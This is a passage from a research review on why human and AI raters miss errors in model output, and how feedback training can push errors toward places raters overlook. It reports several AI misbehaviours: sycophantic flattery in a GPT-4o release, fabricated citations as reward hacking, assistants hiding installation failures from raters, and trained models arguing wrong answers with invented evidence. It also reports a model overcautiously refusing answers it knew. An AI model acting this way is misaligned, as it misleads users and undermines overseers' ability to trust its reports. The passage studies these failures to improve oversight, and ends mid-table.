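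The study is weaker evidence that experts notice more errors, because that link is partly built into the measure. Correcting Claude counts toward a high expertise rating, so users who catch mistakes will tend to be rated as experts whatever they knew beforehand. The link between expertise and success is open to the same doubt, since correcting an error may both rescue the session and raise the user's rating. Knowledgeable users whose sessions went smoothly also had less opportunity to show what they knew. Rating users only on their first message would avoid much of this problem, but the rating would be based on less information.

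The measures of success and failure also depend on what users notice. Suppose Claude gives two people the same bookkeeping script, which mishandles the end of the month. An accountant points out the fault, and Claude repairs it. Because the objection counts as a sign of failure, the session may be classed as troubled. A novice thanks Claude and saves the script, so that session may be classed as a verified success. If this happens often, the novices' true success rate is below 15%. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether people later used or discarded the code.

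Experts ran into trouble less often, and the average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. This suggests that experts got stuck on harder problems, which would make their higher recovery rate more impressive, although estimated value is only a crude measure of difficulty.

The abandonment figures are perhaps the most relevant to how providers learn about errors. An expert who explains what went wrong gives the provider a usable correction, while a novice who gives up may leave only a failed session with no explanation. A developer who built a training set from users' corrections would therefore have more examples of the problems that experts meet, and fewer of the routine ones that make novices give up.

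Experts also have more to check each time. A typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. So an expert may notice a larger share of the errors and still miss more in total.

### Checks that leave no trace

People may examine an AI's work less closely when it looks finished. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations from one week in January, each with several exchanges between the user and Claude. It used classifiers to detect 11 behaviours that it associates with using AI well, such as stating a goal clearly or questioning the model's reasoning.

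In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

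One explanation is that a polished document looks as if somebody has already checked it. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that users may have checked the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Classifiers given only the conversation would count those users as not having checked.

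If a log contains few objections to a class of error, users may have failed to recognise the errors, or they may have recognised them and fixed them elsewhere. The log shows only the product of the detection rate and the reporting rate, not each rate separately. If users detect 20% of errors and report 5% of those, they report 1% of all errors. Users who detect 5% and report 20% of those also report 1%, but they miss 95% of errors rather than 80%.

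Users who kept refining the work with Claude, instead of accepting its first response, were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning and 4 times as likely to identify missing context. Longer conversations don't necessarily make people more critical, since critical people may continue for longer, and each extra message is another chance for a classifier to find the behaviour. Anthropic did not separate users by their knowledge of the subject, so the study can't show whether experts are less easily reassured by a polished result.

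### Approval from users who have been misled

Some users come to believe a model's false statement and thank the model for it. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values.

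Users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of these conversations than of conversations in general. The same was true where the transcript showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these users told Claude that it had opened their eyes. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that did not fit their own values. In many of those transcripts, users expressed regret, for example by saying that a message Claude had written for them "wasn't me".

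One would expect this pattern if ratings depend on whether users recognise the problem. A user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while a user who has accepted a conspiracy theory thinks the conversation was a success. But the comparison is observational, and users rated whole conversations with no alternative answer to compare, so they may have valued something else in the conversation, such as sympathy.

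The share of rated conversations with these problems rose during the year. *Who's in Charge?* suggests several possible causes. One, which the formula predicts, is that users have fewer simple failures to complain about as models improve, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback even if they are no more common in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval ratings also played a part in OpenAI's decision to release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, even though some of its testers had doubts. OpenAI's own account and later interviews with its staff describe how the company handled those doubts.

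Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the first signs came in March, before the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The emails were not complaints. Altman recognised that something odd was happening and asked colleagues to look into it.

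In April, OpenAI engineers built many candidate versions of the next update and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the company treated return visits as an important measure of success.

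Next, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and voiced its doubts. Accounts differ about how clearly the team described the problem. OpenAI says the testers gave no explicit warning about sycophancy, and explains that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who say the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but did not formally report it. In that case, the testers had recognised the error, but their warning was weakened before the launch decision.

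OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the managers had no figure for it to weigh against the favourable results. They went ahead with the release, which began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. In one widely mocked exchange, the chatbot told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

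The testers were experts in how models behave, and the fault they sensed was in their own field. The episode is therefore not evidence that doctors or lawyers would notice more than ordinary users. Recognizing the fault also did not require specialist knowledge, since members of the public identified the flattery within hours of encountering it.

The A/B tests missed the sycophancy even though their users were much like those who later complained. The company measured only those users' ratings, choices and habits, and a person may enjoy a compliment, give it a thumbs-up and still think, if asked, that the chatbot flatters too much. The audience was also larger after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even one complaint per 100,000 users would have meant 5,000 complaints. On social media, people could also compare examples and see that the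 praise was not meant for them in particular.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra testing phase with volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers who can describe a fault in words should be more useful than more ratings, which would only have measured approval of HH more precisely.

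A single failure is limited evidence that testers should always be trusted over users. Companies publish explanations of releases that go wrong, but they seldom report the times when testers felt uneasy and the model turned out to be fine, so the testers' rate of false alarms is unknown.

The public complaints also revealed only the most obvious part of the problem. Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored was itself too flattering, but the company wanted to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who fell into delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT that spring and summer. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

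After August, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, but it didn't depend on users recognising and reporting a problem, which many people in a delusion could not do.

### Failures that appear when lay people use a model

Some failures arise from the way inexperienced people use a model, so adding more expert users would not reveal every failure. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions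 that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each imagined being the patient in one or two of the scenarios. Some had help from one of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

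| Who names at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models were capable of helping, but in about a quarter of cases they failed to identify a relevant condition when participants described the symptoms themselves. In roughly another third, a relevant condition came up in the conversation but not in the participant's answer. Compared with participants who used the models, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often, in around 43% of cases.

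Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A patient may not know to mention the symptoms that a doctor would ask about.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

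Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants sent the chatbot very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In real use, the second person might have thanked the chatbot and followed its advice.

A clinician testing the same model might never see these failures. Someone who knows that a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck can indicate bleeding would probably put both in the prompt, and would recognise the right diagnosis in a list of suggestions. The usual substitutes for real users did not reveal the failures either. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of participants succeeded. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7%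 of the time, and it had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

The study had no group of clinicians, so it can't show that these failures happen only to lay people. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors using a language model also did worse than the model alone. The participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might try harder or be too worried to think clearly. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues caution that higher scores on medical tests would not be enough to show that they are.

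In the formula, failures like these change the share exposed. If 1,000 pieces of wrong advice appear only in lay users' conversations, clinicians see none of them, so their 70% detection rate makes no difference. At the lay rates in the earlier example, the provider would receive five reports. If it paid clinicians to read a random 5% of those conversations, and they recognised 70% of the errors, they would find 35. This would work less well when a user had left out a crucial symptom, because a clinician could notice at most that the chatbot had failed to ask about it.

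## Whether training moves errors to where raters miss them

Raters' incomplete feedback also trains the next model. When raters notice that an answer is wrong, they vote against it, and training makes answers like it rarer. Their votes don't penalize errors they miss, and if they like a wrong answer for its length or confident tone, training can make such answers more common. Over time, a growing share of the remaining errors should be ones that raters don't notice.

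*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes invented references as an unusually clear case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. An answer with made-up references looks sourced, and only someone who looks them up will discover that it isn't. Checking is expensive, so developers who collect preference data skip it.

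### What can happen to an error that raters miss

Errors that raters miss may survive training. They may also make up a larger share of the remaining errors as training removes the others. Or the model may learn to make its errors more convincing, so that raters miss more of them.

Suppose a model makes 100 formatting errors and 100 dosage errors on a fixed set of questions. Raters catch 90% of the formatting errors and 10% of the dosage errors, and training removes the same percentage of each type. In the last column of the table, the model has also learned to cite a guideline for its doses, and raters catch only 5% of the remaining dosage errors.

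| | Before training | After training | After training, with more convincing doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting errors | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Dosage errors | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Dosage errors as a share of all errors | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Dosage errors that raters catch | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| False approval rate, all errors | 50% | 82% | 86.5% |

Training has halved the number of errors, so the model is better. Yet the overall false approval rate rises from 50% to 82%, even though no error has become more convincing. Researchers who looked only at the overall rate could mistake this change in the mix of errors for the model becoming more persuasive, so they need to compare the same kinds of error before and after training. They also need reference labels, because approval can rise when the output improves. The trained readers who came to prefer fine-tuned prose, for example, may have been responding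 to better writing.

Errors that raters miss don't always persist through training. A model may have learned the right answer in earlier training, and the truth may be the simplest pattern that fits most of the raters' votes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker one and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. They expect mistakes to persist when a simple habit, such as agreeing with the user, earns a lot of reward.

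*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that strong models misbehaved more in areas their weaker teachers did not know, and that the problem grew with the gap in ability. But this may just be because the weaker teachers gave more wrong labels on material that the stronger models knew.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model when raters have incomplete information. Their rater sees some of what the AI did, guesses the rest and tends to choose whichever option looks better on that guess. The training algorithm treats the choice as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited data, it trains the model to maximise an apparent value:

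apparent value = sum over everything that might have happened of (probability the rater gives it × its true value)

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure that appears in the log is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later. Half of all attempts succeed. The true values are:

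showing errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5

hiding errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5

A rater who finds nothing in the log assigns probability q to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. To this rater, hiding errors looks worth 3 − 2.5q, which is more than 2.5 when q is below 0.2. If raters are that trusting, training favours the assistant that hides its failures. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the assistant switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

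Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a rater who takes this to mean that nothing happened will reward long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this fault overjustification and the previous one deceptive inflation. They prove that behaviour that looks best to the rater but is not truly the best must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

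A lay rater who reads a wrong dose is in a similar position, even though the whole answer is on the screen. The rater has to guess whether the dose is right, and a confident reference to a guideline can make it seem more likely to be right without making it any safer. The comparison is inexact because the rater in the theory has stable beliefs and makes reasonable choices based on them, an assumption that Lang and colleagues describe as optimistic.

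They also tried telling the algorithm what the rater believes. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the version given this information found it in three, in one case by luck. In the fourth, raters' choices did not contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad. Outside a simulation, a developer would have to find out what raters believe, and experts and lay raters would believe different things about the same answer.

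Harris and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea. They trained a model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When told after training that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions of the evaluator. The method failed in three of the nine training runs, and real raters have no known suggestibility score.

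Raters' random mistakes do less harm in training than the mistakes they share, as is also the case in preference data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. If a judge randomly approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the training signal falls to 60% of its full strength (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) but still pushes the model toward correct answers. In controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors delayed training, stalled it or made it collapse, depending on their type.

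*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every sufficiently capable model ends up telling evaluators what they already believe. The proof concerns idealised models, so it doesn't show how close today's models are to doing this.

### Human evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with people. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs, each of which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

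Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and another that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

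They then had people judge answers to 250 questions in each task. For reading, they hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. For programming, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

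| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

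Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had only one wrong answer, so the model gave the same answer both times and only its argument changed. A different mix of errors therefore cannot explain a change in false approval on the reading task. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable.

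In programming, training could change the bugs themselves. Programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. This roughly matches the selection argument's prediction, since the reward had penalised only the bugs that easy tests find. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which could hide any kind of bug.

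Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers in a further experiment, correctness rose and false approval increased much less. The flawed rewards therefore seem to be the main cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

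### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they describe rerunning the reading task with the general reward. They got a similar result, but the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before RLHF, the model had already chosen B in 88.5% of cases.

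They traced the problem to the code, which cut the text given to the model to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. Since neither the trained model nor the reward model usually had enough information to determine the right answer, the trained model could raise its score only by sounding right.

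Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

They also ran the newer setup without the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which suggests that the passages account for most of the improvement. But accuracy had fallen as the reward rose in the original setup, and it did not do so here, so the decline must also have depended on the older model or on another detail they had changed.

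Chandna and colleagues' evidence on programming is weaker. Their code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions because they exceeded the model's input limit. It also limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model or the reading model with the task-specific reward.

Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have too little time to check every answer against a long text, and they point to earlier research that restricted judges in a similar way. They add that common training software also shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that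 the original paper did not mention these restrictions, and that the judges in the earlier research had other information to rely on.

A judge that cannot check the text is a reasonable stand-in for a lay rater reading a medical answer. But the evaluators in the human trial had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The reading model was also at an unusual disadvantage because it usually had too little text to work out the answer, whereas a medical chatbot can often produce the right dose and win approval by giving it. The original experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the judge can determine the right answer than of what RLHF normally does.

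Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the trials with people, so their re-examination does not settle whether training makes errors harder for people to notice. Their repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those answers may have been more convincing than its earlier mistakes. The total harm might still have fallen. If the false approval rate had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and about 20 after it.

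Chandna and colleagues write that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products that developers trained on users' feedback. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits that description. But Chandna and colleagues question how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators, and they think the original experiment greatly exaggerated it.

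Neither study compares evaluators with different levels of expertise, which Wen and colleagues list among their limitations. The ten programming students had training in the subject, but their false approval rate still rose by 18.3 points. This shows that some training doesn't fully protect evaluators from being misled, but the study had no novices or professional engineers for comparison, so it can't show how much the students' knowledge helped.

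### Varying what the judge knows

Researchers can repeat the same training with AI judges of different ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them for solutions the judge rated convincing. The judges received each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for one of the models, trained with three judges from the same family. A judge's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

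| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Trained model's accuracy on new problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The better judge prevented the loss of accuracy, but it still accepted far more wrong answers than before. It approved one solution that worked out three numbers correctly, 5, 8 and 28, and then gave their sum as 31. Noticing that mistake requires more care than knowledge. A judge's size was also an imperfect guide to how badly the model fooled it, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers varied widely.

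A larger model in the same study gained 5.4 points in accuracy when Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The model in the table had no clear gain from that reward either, so the judge isn't the reason that model failed to improve.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) has clearer evidence of persuasion. A model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on its verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers after training, up from 65%. A larger judge that had played no part in training accepted 77%, up from 57%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing in general.

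Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning step by step to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning, the gap between approval and accuracy shrank from 74 points to between 9 and 13. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so higher accuracy lowers the largest possible gap. The repaired reading experiment is consistent with this, since accuracy rose with the reward once the model could work out the answer.

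Missed errors can also persist through training without becoming more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short programs. One group was rewarded for passing an average of about three tests per task, and the other for passing about 105. With the weaker tests, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests in the first quarter of training, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. This share also didn't grow when Zhang extended training from 400 to 800 steps. The models had already been writing the same kinds of wrong program before training. On new tasks, the group with weaker tests did only 0.20 points worse than the other. Larger models might give a different result.

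### What spreads to new questions

One likely reason for the difference is that a gap in a test affects only one task, while a habit that sways a judge can work on every question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined what carries over. In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with graders that had different levels of knowledge.

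When a judge wrongly rewarded an answer, the model memorised that answer for that question. On the training questions, judges approved wrong answers from the models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Good feedback also had little effect on new questions. Models trained on the answer key or with a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a model trained on its own most common answers.

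General preferences did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers in all eight runs. A judge's doubts about a whole category carried over too. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. The model it trained said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it could previously name, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges shared the doubt.

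If human feedback works the same way, a lay rater approving one wrong dose, or an expert correcting it, would have a limited effect. But raters who reward confident wording, or who distrust a whole class of sound advice, would affect answers to questions that nobody had rated. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers with AI graders, so it is uncertain whether long medical or legal answers follow the same pattern.

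## Weighting feedback by the rater's expertise

Feedback from raters who miss an error can steer training the wrong way, so developers could give more weight to raters who are likely to recognise it. First they have to find out which raters are reliable on which questions. Sometimes they know this in advance and can send each item to a suitable rater. Otherwise they can estimate reliability from how often raters agree with one another, or estimate it while training the model.

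### Sending each item to a suitable rater

*TripScore* (2025) recruited 203 travel experts to judge AI-written travel plans and gave each expert plans for destinations they knew.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how much an algorithm could gain from this kind of matching. They started from the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter β, which describes how closely a rater's choices follow the rewards, and let β depend on the two options being compared as well as on the rater. A rater's β is close to 1 in the middle of their speciality and falls towards zero outside it.

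They tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, with four simulated teachers. The algorithm chose two clips of behaviour that its reward networks scored differently, asked the teacher with the highest β for that pair to compare them, and added the answer to the reward model's training data. Compared with picking teachers at random, this raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 for balancing and from 259 to 890 for walking. The balancing result is less certain, because each average covers only five runs and the standard deviation was about 335 with either method.

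Some comparisons require expertise in more than one field. A doctor and a lawyer would both struggle to choose between an answer with a wrong dose and one with a wrong statute. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by comparing similar clips. This raised the walking reward further, to 950, but lowered the balancing reward to 580, possibly because near-identical clips give the reward model little information.

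Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm every teacher's true β for every comparison, so it did not have to work out who was expert. They point out that nobody has this information about real people. Their results therefore show how much a developer could gain from knowing each rater's expertise, but not how to determine it.

Liu and colleagues describe later methods that choose both which comparison to ask about and which rater to ask, to learn as much as possible from each question. Many of these methods assume that a rater is equally expert in every context. Under that assumption, an algorithm would keep sending questions to the same few people, whatever the subject.

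### Estimating reliability from agreement

If a developer doesn't know which raters are reliable, their votes may provide some evidence. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as true, then calculates how often each rater flags the items judged wrong and how often they flag the items judged correct. It uses these rates to weight the votes and recalculate how likely each item is to be wrong. It repeats both calculations with the new verdicts until the results settle.

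The weight of a rater's verdict depends on how much more often the rater gives it to wrong answers than to correct ones:

weight = ln(share of wrong answers that get this verdict ÷ share of correct answers that get it)

Suppose a rater flags 40% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. A flag from this rater has a weight of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.05) = 2.08, which is strong evidence of an error. A pass has a weight of ln(0.60 ÷ 0.95) = −0.46, which is weak evidence that the answer is correct. If a rater is equally accurate on wrong and correct answers, their flags and passes have the same strength, ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)).

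Dawid–Skene can work well when annotators' mistakes are independent. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with five experts and seven mediocre annotators, in which Dawid–Skene recovered the true label 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often than a majority vote. In another simulation, two of the twelve annotators were adversarial and annotators made different mistakes on different categories. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points because Dawid–Skene estimates a separate error rate for each category.

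*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls scoring raters by how often they agree with other raters "a popularity contest for labels". Agreement is a good sign of accuracy only if the other raters are usually right.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to preference data, with three possible verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or tie). The method discards pairs it infers are ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree. One of the paper's datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts.

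Training Llama-3-8B on MultiPref with the new method gave a win rate of 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, compared with 43.7% for ordinary training. Dropping the pairs on which annotators felt least confident gave 45.2%, about half of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, the new method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it did better in most of the other comparisons.

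These gains don't show that the method identified the experts. Huang and colleagues did not separate domain experts from other annotators when they analyzed the reliability scores. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no record of who gave which rating, so they treated ratings in the same list position as if they came from one person. Most win rates still improved, so part of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs. The method raised the share of MultiPref pairs counted as ties from 12% to 29%. If experts and crowd workers disagree because only the experts noticed an error, the method may discard the pair and lose the experts' correction.

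### Learning reliability while training the model

Dawid–Skene needs several votes on each item, which many datasets don't have. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this requirement by estimating reliability during training. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K options:

P(rater gives this label) = β × (model's probability for the label) + (1 − β) ÷ K

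Here β runs from 0, for a rater who guesses, to 1, for a rater whose labels follow the model's predictions. Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. Suppose a rater chooses one of four options, and the model gives that option a probability of 10%. If the rater's β is 0.9, 78% of the label's probability in the formula comes from knowledge and the rest from guessing, so the label has 78% of its normal effect on the model. If β is 0.1, the label has 4% of its normal effect.

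Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on labels from real crowd workers, who were not subject specialists. For a dataset about personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, they combined the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the method reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, it reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid–Skene and 84.9% for a majority vote. The gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool, which would have fewer workers at either extreme. The method made almost no difference when the labels came from trained raters of similar quality.

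The method is much weaker when there are only two options. In a simulation with the two-choice test PIQA, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. A β of 0.8 would match 90% accuracy, since a guesser is right half the time, but the method learned 0.28. It still ranked the good rater first, and accuracy improved, but the learned value was a poor measure of how far to trust that rater. This is a serious limitation for RLHF because most preference data consist of two-way choices.

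Ghiasvand and colleagues also had three simulated raters, only one of them reliable, label every item. On a science test with four options, the model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19.4%, worse than guessing, while REALM's scored 56.6%. REALM probably did better because the language model could already answer some of the questions correctly, so its answers tended to match the reliable rater's. That would not help with the model's own errors. If the model tends to give a wrong dose, its answers will match those of raters who approve the dose, and REALM will treat the specialist who objects as someone guessing.

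Other methods also allow for raters who are usually wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust value and reverse the rater's votes if that value is negative. But changing the sign of every reward and every trust value would leave the model's predicted votes the same, so the right version can't be determined from the votes alone. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. With this assumption, the method chose the right version about 99% of the time in their simulations.

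The assumption can fail on specialist questions. In the earlier invented example, lay raters chose the correct answer 40% of the time and experts 90%. If nine lay raters and one expert judged only such pairs, the method would probably treat the lay raters as reliable and reverse the expert's votes, which are the best evidence for the correct answers. Mixing in easier pairs, on which lay raters are usually right, should prevent this.

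Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested a similar method on 250,249 judgements by crowd workers about which of two faces was older. The method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for the standard Bradley–Terry model. It had little to correct because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool, methods that estimate reliability stayed much more accurate than those that don't.

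| Method | Where reliability values come from | Raters in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best-teacher selection (Daniels-Koch and Freedman) | The researchers supply them | Simulated |
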